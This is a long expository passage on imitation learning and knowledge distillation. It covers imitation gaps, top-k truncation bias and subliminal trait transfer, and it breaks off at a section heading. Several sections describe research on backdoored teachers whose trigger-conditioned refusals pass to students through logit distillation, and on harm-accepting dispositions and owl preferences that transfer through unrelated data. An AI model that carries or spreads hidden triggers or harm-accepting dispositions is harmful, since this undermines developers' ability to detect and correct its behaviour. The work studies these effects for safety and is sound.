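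The objection is sound if the predictor can represent the person's behaviour. With enough demonstrations, it will predict quick success 95% of the time, and there is no gap in ability. Even a learner that can't do everything the person does may fail only at the tasks beyond its ability, as long as learning those tasks badly doesn't interfere with the rest.

But it doesn't help the robot in Christiano's case. Suppose a Bayesian predictor considers two policies, each of which stacks quickly once in a million trials. Otherwise, one always fails, while the other fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly the rest of the time. A quick success by the person is equally unlikely under both policies, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. Each failure is about 20 times as likely under the policy that always fails. After 100 demonstrations with five failures, the evidence favours that policy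 by $20^5$, or 3.2 million to one.

More demonstrations only strengthen this conclusion. The robot has learned the only thing the person does that it can also do, which is to knock the pile over. The robot can stack slowly, but the person doesn't, so the objection's guarantee doesn't cover slow stacking. The participant is therefore right that the developer wants more than imitation, but in saying so concedes Christiano's point.

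The post's larger question is whether imitation is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend it against six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Those arguments don't cover the block-stacking robot, which is too limited to copy the person.

### When the learner cannot see what the demonstrator sees

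Christiano also considers a person who has information the AI lacks. He treats this as a minor difficulty, because the AI can predict what the person will do from the inputs it does have. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, show that an AI that acts on such predictions can perform poorly.

One of their examples is a lighthouse on a line of positions from $-N$ to $N$. The learner starts in the middle, and its goal is at one end or the other with equal probability. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. The learner sees only $i$ positions to either side but remembers where it has been.

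A sensible student would walk in one direction until it could see the end of the line, then turn round and walk to the other end if the goal wasn't there. The teacher never has to search. It goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half, and the two cases look the same to the student until it can see an end. Training with cross-entropy therefore teaches the student to go left or right with equal probability at every step until an end comes into view.

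The average number of steps follows from the set-up. The teacher needs $N$, a student that searches needs $2N - i$, and a student that takes random steps needs $(N-i)^2 + N$, because a random walk takes $d^2$ steps on average to get $d$ positions away from its start. For a student that can see one position to either side, this gives:

| Distance to each end | Teacher | Student that searches | Student trained by imitation |
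|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| 50 | 50 | 99 | 2,451 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 | 9,901 |

The student could reach the goal in about twice the teacher's time by searching for it. It lacks only an example of searching, because the teacher already had the goal's location.

### Why the student learns an average

Weihs and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the student can represent any policy based on its observations, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy is

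$$\pi_S(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_T(a \mid s) \mid \text{the student observes } o\big]$$

Here $s$ is the full state, $o$ is what the student observes of it and $a$ is an action. The student's probability for an action is the teacher's probability for that action, averaged over all the states that produce the same observation.

The student must use the same probabilities in all the states it can't tell apart. Its average cross-entropy over those states equals its cross-entropy against the teacher's average distribution, which is lowest when the student matches that average. Because this is the exact minimum, neither more data nor longer training can improve the result. The remaining difference between student and teacher is called the imitation gap.

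The average also depends on which states the student trains on. In the lighthouse example, the researchers weight all states equally, including ones that a wandering student would reach. A student trained only on recordings of the teacher can learn something different. The teacher never changes direction, so every recording that starts with a step to the right continues to the right. A student that remembers its last step would choose a direction at random and stick to it. In half its episodes, it would reach the empty end of the line. The recordings never include that situation, so the student would have no example of turning round.

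The same averaging can make a student's rare reports useless. Take again the teacher that reports a fifth of the faults in office tasks, one in 200 of which is faulty, and suppose it knows about the faults from a private note. The developer removes the note from the training transcripts, and nothing else in them distinguishes a faulty task from a sound one. The student learns to report a fault in 0.1% of all tasks:

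| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on faulty tasks | 20% | 0.1% |
| Reports on sound tasks | 0% | 0.1% |
| Reports on all tasks | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only one in 200 of the student's reports would be about a faulty task. A test on ordinary tasks would still suggest that the behaviour had survived, because the student produces reports at the same overall rate as the teacher.

Under reverse KL, the student's best log-odds are instead the average of the teacher's log-odds over the states that look alike to the student. If the teacher has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting on a sound task, the student's best rate is about one in a million on every task, a thousand times lower than under forward KL. The teacher's higher reporting rate on faulty tasks barely raises this average because 199 out of 200 tasks are sound.

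### Teachers that know too much

A teacher with more information can be worse to learn from, even though it performs better. Weihs and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse task by varying how far the student and teacher could see. A student with the same view as its teacher performed almost as well as that view allowed. If the teacher could see even slightly further, the student did much worse, though the largest differences in view didn't always produce the worst students.

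In another of their tasks, the agent chooses one of four doors. The first is worth 1 point but needs a ten-digit code. Of the three unlocked doors, one is worth 2 points and two are worth −2 points each, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door worth 2 points. A student that copies it picks one of the unlocked doors at random and scores −0.67 on average. The best imitation method in the experiment scored −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone scored 0.

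The researchers' own method scored 1, the best possible score for a student that doesn't know where the prize is. It trains a second output of the student's network by imitation alone and measures how far this output is from the teacher's actions. A large difference suggests the student lacks the information to copy the teacher, so the method relies less on imitation there and more on reward.

Robotics developers often meet this problem because a simulator can give a teacher information that a physical robot can't measure, such as contact forces or the exact shape of the ground. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that exact imitation may be impossible if the student can't infer that information from its past observations. The student then has to learn a response that works without that information, or it needs more sensors.

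For language models, the extra information is often the answer. Some on-policy distillation methods show the teacher a correct solution while it scores text from a student that hasn't seen one. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) calls the teacher's targets unreachable when they put probability on tokens that are unlikely under the student at that point. Training on such targets can push the student away from step-by-step reasoning and towards shortcuts that work only for a model that already has the answer. Such reasoning is like slow stacking in that the student needs it even though the teacher doesn't.

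*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examines two methods that train a model to imitate the predictions it makes when shown privileged information, such as the correct answer. Across Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. The paper attributes most of the gains to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the models already had. This suggests that giving a teacher the answer doesn't reliably teach a student how to find it, although the student's missing information is only one possible reason.

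### Training teachers that students can copy

A developer can train the teacher to behave in a way that the student can copy, rather than correct the student afterwards. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, start from the condition that the teacher's action depends only on what the student observes, which makes the imitation gap zero. In the lighthouse example, the teacher would then have to search too, and its demonstrations would show the student how.

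RAIL uses two networks, called encoders, to turn the teacher's and the student's observations into a shared representation. It trains them to produce matching outputs for two views of the same moment and different outputs for different moments, which favours information that both the teacher and the student can observe. The teacher then learns from the shared representation by reinforcement learning, and the finished policy takes its input from the student's encoder.

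One test closely resembles the lighthouse example. An agent starts in the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 60 steps to reach a target in one of the corners. Only the teacher can see the target. Every method in the table except the last one trains a teacher.

| Method | Teacher's success rate | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| SITT, which penalises the teacher for actions the student can't match | 0.93 | 0.37 |
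| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAIL, with rewards also training the encoders | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning by the student alone | none | 1.00 |

Behaviour cloning's 24% is about what a student would achieve by picking one corner at random and never trying another. Checking all four corners takes at most 28 steps, so the student had plenty of time to search. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, every imitation method they had compared with RAIL matched the teacher or came close. This is good evidence that missing information caused the failures, rather than a weakness in the training methods.

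The researchers also trained a small network to predict the target corner from RAIL's representation of the teacher's first observation. It was right 25.4% of the time, about chance level, but it identified the agent's own position every time. When the researchers also used rewards to train the encoders, the teacher still did well but the student's success rate fell to 28%, because the encoders learned to pass on information that only the teacher had.

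The same researchers' earlier *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a task in which an agent collects boxes in a room. The teacher knows where all the boxes are and could fetch them without turning its camera, but the student sees only what is in front of it. The student can copy the teacher only if the teacher turns towards each box as if it needed to look.

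These results come from simulated tasks chosen because the teacher and student see different things. In the corner task, the student also learned perfectly by reinforcement learning alone, so it didn't need a teacher. On harder tasks with camera images, RAIL did better than reinforcement learning alone, with a success rate of 98% compared with 78% in the box task. RAIL needs matching observations from the teacher and student at every moment, which a simulator can supply but a collection of finished transcripts may not.

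Success rates also don't measure how much speed the teacher gives up. In the corner task, a teacher that can see the target reaches it in 4 steps, while one that has to search needs at least 16 on average.

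## What distillation passes on and what it drops

A student with the necessary skill and information can still fail to learn a rare action if the training signal barely records that action. A developer can train the student on text sampled from the teacher, on the teacher's full probabilities for the next token, or on only the largest of those probabilities, and this choice affects which behaviours the student learns.

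### How each training signal records a rare action

Suppose again that the teacher reports a fault with probability 0.001 on every task. Every report begins with the same token, and no other reply does. The developer has 1,000 transcripts, so there are 1,000 points at which a report could begin.

| Training signal | What the student receives at the 1,000 points |
|---|---|
| Sampled text | One report on average, and none with a probability of 37% |
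| All probabilities | A target of 0.001 at every point |
| The 50 largest probabilities, including the report's token | A target slightly above 0.001 at every point |
| The 50 largest probabilities, without the report's token | A target of zero at every point |
| 50 random draws from the teacher's probabilities | A target of about 0.02 at roughly 49 points and zero at the others |

Sampled text gives a very noisy estimate of the rate. Over 1,000 transcripts, the standard error is as large as the rate itself.

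But text has the advantage of showing the whole report, whereas a probability vector covers only the next token. If the teacher carried on without reporting in a transcript, the vector shows how often a report should have begun there, but not how the report would have continued. The student has to complete it from what it already knows, which is easy if it could write reports before distillation and hard if it has never seen their format.

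### How truncation biases the student

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing full probability vectors for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. To save space, developers often keep only the $k$ largest probabilities at each position, a method called top-k.

Anshumann and colleagues show that top-k gives the student a biased picture of the teacher. Let $x_i$ be the student's score for token $i$, $p_i$ the student's probability for it and $t_i$ the teacher's. With full vectors, the gradient of the loss is

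$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = p_i - t_i$$

so training stops changing the score once the two probabilities are equal. With top-k, let $S$ be the total probability of the tokens the developer kept. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = S\,p_i - t_i \;\text{ for kept tokens,} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = S\,p_i \;\text{ for dropped tokens}$$

The student's probability for a kept token settles at $t_i/S$, which is higher than the teacher's probability $t_i$. If the kept tokens hold 98% of the teacher's probability ($S = 0.98$), a token at 60% rises to 61%. For a dropped token, the gradient is positive whenever the student gives it any probability, so every training step pushes that probability further towards zero.

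Whether distillation passes on a report therefore depends on the rank of the report's opening token. At most 1,000 tokens can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, so a developer who keeps the top 1,000 always keeps the report's opening token. A developer who keeps only the top 50 may drop it, especially at the start of a reply, where the teacher has many possible openings.

Truncation can suppress a report even when the transcript contains one. If the report's first token is outside the teacher's top 50, its target is zero at the point where the teacher wrote it. The tokens after it are probably in the top 50, so the student learns those normally. In principle, the student could learn to complete a report and to tell good wording from bad while learning never to begin one. This prediction follows from the formulas, but Anshumann and colleagues measured average loss and calibration, not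 rare behaviours.

Three simple repairs fix the total probability of the dropped tokens but don't restore each token's share:

- Spreading the missing 2% evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives the report's token about 0.00000016, some 6,000 times too little.
- Pooling all the dropped tokens into one "ghost token" gives the student the right total, but the student divides it among them as it already did.
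- Adding the missing 2% to whichever token occurs in the text gives the report's token a target of 0.02 once in a thousand transcripts and zero otherwise. The average is 0.00002, a fiftieth of the correct value.

Anshumann and colleagues' correction draws tokens at random from the teacher's probabilities and uses each token's share of the draws as its target. A rare token's target is usually zero and occasionally far too high, but it is correct on average. With 50 draws at each of 1,000 points, the standard error of the report's rate is 14% of the rate, compared with 100% for sampled text.

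They tested the methods by training 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the teacher. Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its predictions and how often those predictions are right.

| Training signal | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.37 | 0.3% |
| 12 largest probabilities | 2.50 | 4.7% |
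| 50 largest probabilities | 2.40 | 1.8% |
| Random draws, 12 distinct tokens on average | 2.35 | 0.2% |
| All probabilities | 2.34 | 0.2% |

Both top-k students ended with a higher loss than the student trained on text alone, although they did slightly better on general language tests. Training on random draws worked nearly as well as training on the full vectors and required storing about 0.01% of the values. In a separate check on a smaller model, the gradient from random draws was within 4 degrees of the full gradient, while the gradient from the 12 largest probabilities was 58 degrees away.

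### The digit the student never saw

Full probabilities can also teach a student about a situation missing from its data. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small student network to classify handwritten digits from a larger teacher network's probabilities, after removing every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still received the teacher's probability for "3" with each remaining image, and that probability was higher for a 2 that looked like a 3 than for one that didn't.

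| | Errors on the 1,010 images of a 3 | Errors on other digits | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student as trained | 133 | 73 | 206 |
| After raising the bias for "3" by 3.5 | 14 | 95 | 109 |

The student classified 87% of the 3s correctly without any adjustment. Most of its errors came from the bias for "3", a constant that the network adds to that digit's score for every image. Training had set it too low because "3" was never the right answer. Raising it by 3.5 multiplies the odds of answering "3" by 33. The student then classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly but made 22 more errors on other digits. Hinton and colleagues chose the value that worked best on the test images, so the adjusted results slightly overstate its accuracy.

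A student trained only on 7s and 8s also did surprisingly well. It initially misclassified 47.3% of the test images, but this fell to 13.2% after the researchers lowered its biases for 7 and 8.

The omitted-digit student had learned what distinguishes a 3 but gave that answer too seldom, and raising its bias for 3 largely fixed this. A language model has no single bias for reporting faults, because reports can begin in many ways, and raising the score of a common opening word would change other replies too. The digit test was also an easy case because 3s share many strokes with the digits the student did see. Still, the result qualifies the earlier point that ordinary tasks contain almost no information about rare situations. They can contain some if the ordinary inputs resemble the rare ones and the student receives the teacher's probabilities.

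Hinton and colleagues point out that much of this information lies in the ratios between tiny probabilities. For example, when shown a certain 2, the teacher might rate "3" at one in a million and "7" at one in a billion. Numbers this small hardly affect the loss, so the researchers raised the temperature of both networks during training and returned the student to a temperature of 1 afterwards. If the other wrong digits also start at one in a billion, a temperature of 20 raises the two probabilities to about 12% and 8%.

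The best training temperature depends on the student's size. When the student had at least 300 units in each layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Hinton and colleagues took this to suggest that a student too small to learn everything can benefit from ignoring the teacher's lowest scores. A developer who raises the temperature to preserve rare options may therefore make a small student worse at common ones.

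### A refusal tied to a rare trigger

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared sequence and logit distillation on a behaviour that almost never appears in ordinary use. They trained teachers from two open model families, Qwen and Gemma, to refuse any request that contained a trigger, a piece of text chosen in advance. Such hidden, conditional behaviour is called a backdoor. The teachers refused 98.5–100% of requests with a trigger and 2–5.5% of the same requests without it.

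The students then learned from how the teachers handled 3,000 ordinary questions. Logit distillation used the teacher's 1,000 largest scores at each position. No student saw an example of the backdoor. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused, for the trigger that transferred best.

| Student | Before distillation | Sequence distillation | Logit distillation |
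|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (same size as teacher) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B (same size as teacher) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.1 | 57.5 |

After sequence distillation, the students refused about as often as they had before. Logit distillation passed on more than half of the behaviour, and more of it to students the same size as the teacher than to smaller ones. The logit-distilled students refused only 4–6% of the same requests without the trigger, so most of their refusals were a response to the trigger.

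The 57.5% refusal rate is a best case, because earlier researchers had designed this type of trigger to survive distillation. With the other three triggers, logit-distilled students refused about 22% of triggered requests on average. Across all four triggers, the averages were 31.0% for logit distillation and 1.3% for sequence distillation. When the students learned from number sequences instead of ordinary questions, the averages were 9.9% and 2.1%, respectively.

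Text sampled from a teacher gives the same gradient on average as the teacher's full probabilities, so the size of this difference needs explaining. Sampling noise is a plausible reason. Suppose backdoor training raised the probability of starting a refusal on ordinary questions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. About three of 3,000 sampled replies would be refusals, whereas the teacher's probabilities would show the increase at the start of every reply. If noise is the cause, training on much more sampled text should narrow the difference. Noise would explain a difference in the general rise in refusals, but it doesn't fully explain how students that never saw the trigger learned to respond to it.

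Every teacher had learned one fixed refusal sentence, but no student reproduced it exactly. The logit-distilled students refused in their own words, as one would expect if they had learned from a probability vector to begin a refusal without seeing how the teacher completed it. The researchers examined 60 refusals from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen students, and 14 attributed the refusal to the trigger itself, for example by calling it a likely typo. A developer could easily mistake such a reply for a genuine report of a faulty instruction.

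The researchers used greedy decoding, so a student that gave refusal a 30% chance could have scored zero. They also measured the probability of the fixed refusal sentence after triggered requests. In Gemma-4B, sequence distillation raised the sentence's geometric mean probability per token from about 4% to 25%, but the student still didn't refuse.

This is weak evidence of recognition without production. Even on requests without a trigger, the teachers gave the sentence a probability of about 60–75% per token, because most of its words are predictable once it has begun. To show that a student connects the sentence with the trigger, a researcher would have to compare the student's probability for the sentence with and without the trigger.

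### Benchmark knowledge passes through, but only a little

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and distilled them in the same ways. The students never saw a GPQA question during training. The test was GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that the teachers had trained on.

The four students' average score started at 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It rose to 31.1% with either sequence or logit distillation on ordinary questions. On number sequences, it rose to 29.4% with sequence distillation and 28.2% with logit distillation. The test has 198 questions, so a gain of 3 points is about six more correct answers, and the standard error of a single score is also about 3 points.

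Training on any extra data might raise a score slightly, so the researchers also distilled Qwen3-0.6B from a clean teacher, one that had not trained on the benchmark. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level science questions. Before distillation, Qwen3-0.6B scored 26.3% on GPQA and 50.0% on ARC.

| Distillation data | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
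|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, text | 28.3% | 29.8% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Number sequences, probabilities | 28.3% | 29.3% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary questions, text | 26.3% | 31.3% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Ordinary questions, probabilities | 25.8% | 29.8% | 49.0% | 56.7% |

The benchmark teacher's advantage on GPQA was two or three answers with number sequences, which could easily be chance, and eight to ten with ordinary questions. The ARC results are stronger because that test has 1,172 questions, so the advantage of 3.5 to 8.9 points amounts to 41 to 104 answers. The ARC teacher had trained on separate questions, so its students can't simply have inherited memorised answers, but they may have become better at the subject or at the multiple-choice format. The Gemma students' ARC scores changed by less than one point in either direction, and the researchers ran each benchmark configuration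 only once.

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sequence distillation preserves broad properties, while sparse, conditional ones require more access to the teacher's probabilities. The direction of the results supports this, but the contrast is less clear than it appears. On ordinary questions, the students closed only about 14% of the gap to their teachers on GPQA, whereas logit distillation passed on about 57% of the refusal that transferred best.

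The researchers also tested the two properties differently. For the benchmarks, they compared the likelihoods of the answer options, which is a form of recognition, so a slight change in likelihood could change the answer. For refusals, the student had to write the reply, so a slight change had no effect unless it made refusing the most probable reply. Some of the difference between the two properties may therefore come from testing one by recognition and the other by production. Testing both properties both ways would show how much.

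### Dispositions that affect every reply

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that text can carry a broad disposition. Tang and Yen trained two copies of Qwen3-32B as teachers that made opposite choices when pursuing a business goal risked harming people. Both teachers then answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and only correct answers were kept. Tang and Yen used these answers to train students built on different base models, then tested the students on new business scenarios.

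| Model | Avoids harm, harm-accepting version | Avoids harm, harm-avoiding version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (student) | 31% | 59% | 28 |
| Granite-4.1-8B (student) | 28% | 52% | 23 |

Most of the difference between the teachers reappeared in the students, although the training questions had nothing to do with business decisions or safety. At about 2% of positions, one teacher would have chosen a different next token from the one the other had written. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the loss, the difference fell to 20 points in the Qwen student and 10 in the Granite student. Leaving out the same number of other positions had no such effect.

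These small choices give the student far more evidence than a rare action does. If 2% of token positions are revealing, 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each contain about 4,000 revealing positions, but only about one report of a fault if the teacher reports once in a thousand tasks.

Teachers based on another model, Mistral-Small, had weaker and less consistent effects, and students' willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The strength of the teacher's disposition can also matter. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened teachers' refusals by varying amounts and trained students on the teachers' replies to harmless requests. Qwen2.5 students' compliance with harmful requests rose steadily as their teachers' refusals weakened, while Llama-2 students hardly changed unless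 their teacher complied with over 90% of such requests.

### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

Subliminal learning is when a teacher passes on a trait to a student through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with teachers that wrote number sequences. They also proved that if the student and teacher started from the same model, a small enough imitation step on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training loss.

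A simplified version shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, written as a vector of changes to the shared starting model's parameters. Let the matrix $J$ describe how parameter changes affect the model's outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

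$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is positive unless $J\Delta$ is zero, so any step the student takes is partly in the teacher's direction. For example, if the teacher changed through a small training step on text about owls, the student's step also lowers the loss on that text or leaves it unchanged, even if the student trains only on numbers.

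The formula also implies that nothing passes on if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the student's training inputs, because $J\Delta$ is then zero and so is the student's step. A backdoor that changed nothing without its trigger would therefore be invisible in ordinary data, whether the student trained on text or on probabilities. The teachers in Mansurov and colleagues' study refused slightly more often even without the trigger, so their outputs did contain some trace of the backdoor. The argument covers only small steps from a shared starting point and doesn't predict how much of a trait a student will acquire over a full training run.

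### A trait over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long such a trait lasts when each student becomes the next teacher. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and had each write 30,000 continuations of number sequences. A filter removed every continuation that contained anything except digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the remaining continuations and wrote the numbers for the next copy. This process ran for ten generations.

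The researchers asked each model 20 questions that required choosing an animal, three times each. The first teachers mentioned owls in every reply. On average across the three chains, the first generation trained on numbers mentioned owls in 55.6% of replies, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. The rate fell by almost half in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and then by an average of about 10% of what remained in each later step.

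They also measured a trace of the trait inside the models. For each chain, they averaged the difference in internal activations between the other two chains' teachers and the original model, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. At one of the later layers, the tenth-generation students had moved 58% as far as their teachers, although they mentioned owls only 21% as often.

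The two measurements differed most when the researchers removed the default system prompt, an instruction that had started every conversation during training. The tenth-generation students then mentioned owls in none of 180 replies, but their activations had still moved in the teachers' direction on every question. Without the prompt, the first teachers still mentioned owls in 75–87% of replies. Vo and colleagues' simplest explanation is that the students' preference had become tied to the prompt. A behaviour can therefore appear lost to a developer whose test doesn't match the training conditions.

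The trace can produce the behaviour when a large enough change is made to the model's activations. When the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model was added to the original model's activations, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of replies without the system prompt. Differences taken from two control chains had no effect. The added difference was almost as large as the activations themselves, so the result does not show that the trace would produce the behaviour in normal use.

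These results come from chains known to pass on the trait. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every reply, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because many sequences passed. In a fourth chain, almost no sequences passed, and the trait disappeared.

They also trained only a small set of added parameters, and some researchers they cite report that subliminal learning disappears when training updates the whole model. Mansurov and colleagues updated whole models and still found that training on number sequences raised a student's ARC score, but their result comes from a single run, and the two studies concern different properties.

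### An internal trace is not recognition

The activation measurement shows that the student's internal state differs from the original model's in a direction that the researchers obtained from the teachers. It doesn't show that the silent owl preference is another case of a model recognising what it doesn't produce. Vo and colleagues didn't test recognition, which would mean checking whether the student can tell one behaviour from another. For example, they could have checked whether the student gives a reply that favours owls a higher likelihood than the original model does, or whether it can identify which of two replies its teacher would have written.

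The trace alone also didn't show that the trait was about owls, because the students' activations had moved by a similar amount in a comparison direction that didn't represent any difference between animals. The researchers needed the experiment on the original model to connect the trace to owls.

A student could have the trace without recognition if its activations had shifted but its judgements hadn't. Recognition could also occur in a model that lacks the trace. For example, the original model can presumably identify "owl" as the answer of someone who prefers owls, although it was never trained to prefer them. In the office example, a probe that distinguishes faulty tasks from sound ones would show that the student represents the fault, but not that it judges a report to be the better reply.

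### The same actions, used less evenly

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared 284 software-repair runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that another group had trained on Claude's runs. The student used every type of action its teacher used, such as searching, reading files, editing and running tests, but used them less evenly than the teacher did.

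Entropy measures this evenness. For actions with probabilities $p(v)$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

and an agent that uses $n$ actions equally often has an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits. The student's entropy was 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's. Since $2^{-0.41}$ is about 0.75, this is like going from 40 equally common actions to 30. The student still resembled its teacher closely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half the value for other pairs of agents.

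Neither measurement would reveal the loss of a rare action. If an agent stopped taking an action that made up one in 1,000 of its steps and kept the others in proportion, its entropy would change by at most 0.011 bits. The drop of 0.41 bits must therefore come mainly from common actions. A category such as "edit" covers both routine and unusual edits, so a student could use every category and still have lost some of the behaviours within them. Oderinwale studied only one teacher and one student, and the student's model before distillation may have contributed to the difference.

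Distillation has similarly uneven effects on image classifiers. *Teach Less, Learn More* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared students trained with and without distillation. Distillation raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on roughly 10–50% of the classes, depending on the method and models. For one small student, almost three times as many classes lost accuracy with the largest of three teachers as with the smallest.

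Some of these losses are probably noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 127 of 1,000 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy, but the standard test set has only 50 images per class, so 4 points is two images. The increase with teacher size is harder to explain by chance. It fits Mansurov and colleagues' finding that smaller students inherited less of the backdoor, and it means a student with a better average score may still have lost a particular behaviour.

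### What predicts whether a behaviour survives

In these experiments, the best predictor of whether a student picks up a behaviour is how much that behaviour changes the teacher's outputs on the student's training inputs. The subject of those inputs matters less. A preference for owls passed to the student through lists of numbers, and an attitude to harm through science answers, because each changed many of the teacher's small choices. Sequence distillation did not pass on a refusal that depended on a trigger, because it changed the teacher's ordinary replies very little.

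How rarely people see a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether distillation will pass it on. An attitude to harm may show openly in very few conversations and still affect the wording of most replies. Reporting a duplicated column may be seen just as rarely but have no effect on how the model does other tasks. To check, a developer could measure how much the teacher's next-token probabilities on the planned training data differ from those of a version without the behaviour. If they don't differ, more of the same data is unlikely to help the student learn it.

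The choice of training signal matters most when the difference in probabilities is present but small. Training on the teacher's full probabilities preserves the difference in every transcript. Training on random draws from those probabilities preserves it only on average, but with less noise than training on sampled text, which needs a dataset large enough to contain examples of the rare behaviour. Keeping only the k most likely tokens can erase the difference.

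The student also has to be able to carry out the behaviour once it begins. The logit-distilled students could refuse in their own words because they had already learned to refuse. If a report depends on unfamiliar steps, such as comparing column names one by one, the student needs complete examples, even if it also receives the teacher's full probabilities.

Similarity between student and teacher probably helps, but how much is unclear. Students the same size as the teacher inherited more of the backdoor, but they also started from the same model as the teacher, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the starting model. Tang and Yen's results show that broad dispositions can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting model. No comparable test has shown whether a rare, conditional behaviour can pass between unrelated models through ordinary data.

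## Tests that find rare actions a student fails to reproduce

A developer can test whether a student has lost a rare action by counting the action in sampled output, reading its probability from the model, or comparing the student's output with the teacher's. In the earlier example, the teacher reports a fault in one office task out of 1,000, and the student may report faults less often or not at all.

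### Counting reports

Counting needs a set of tasks, the student and a reliable way to detect a report. The developer samples one reply to each of $n$ independent tasks. By the same formula as for actions missing from demonstrations, a student with a production rate of $3/n$ has a 5% chance of writing no reports. A run without reports thus gives a bound on the production rate $R$:

$$R \lesssim \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{with 95\% confidence}$$

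If 3,000 replies contain no report, the upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound tenfold takes 30,000 replies with no report. If exactly one of $n$ replies contains a report, the bound rises to $4.7/n$.

Showing that the student differs from the teacher takes more replies, because the teacher's count is uncertain too. Suppose both models answer the same number of tasks and the developer finds six reports in total. If the models were equally likely to report, all six would come from the same model 3% of the time. The teacher needs about 7,900 replies to have an 80% chance of producing at least six reports.

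| What the developer wants to show | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| The student's rate is below 1 in 1,000 (no reports seen) | 3,000 |
| The student's rate is below 1 in 10,000 (no reports seen) | 30,000 |
| A student that never reports differs from the teacher | 7,900 from each model |
| A student that reports half as often differs from the teacher | 47,000 from each model |

The last two rows assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

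Well-chosen tasks can greatly reduce the number of replies the test needs. Suppose the teacher reports a fifth of the faults it encounters. If the student replies once to each of 14 different faulty tasks and reports none of the faults, that is enough to show that it has a lower reporting rate than the teacher on such tasks. But the developer has to know what prompts the action. Otherwise, the test needs thousands of ordinary tasks, and 3,000 replies of 200 tokens each total 600,000 tokens.

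Counting can't distinguish between rates far below $1/n$, and it doesn't show why the student fails to report. The count also depends on the detector. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. Another model classified the replies. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

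### Scoring the teacher's reports

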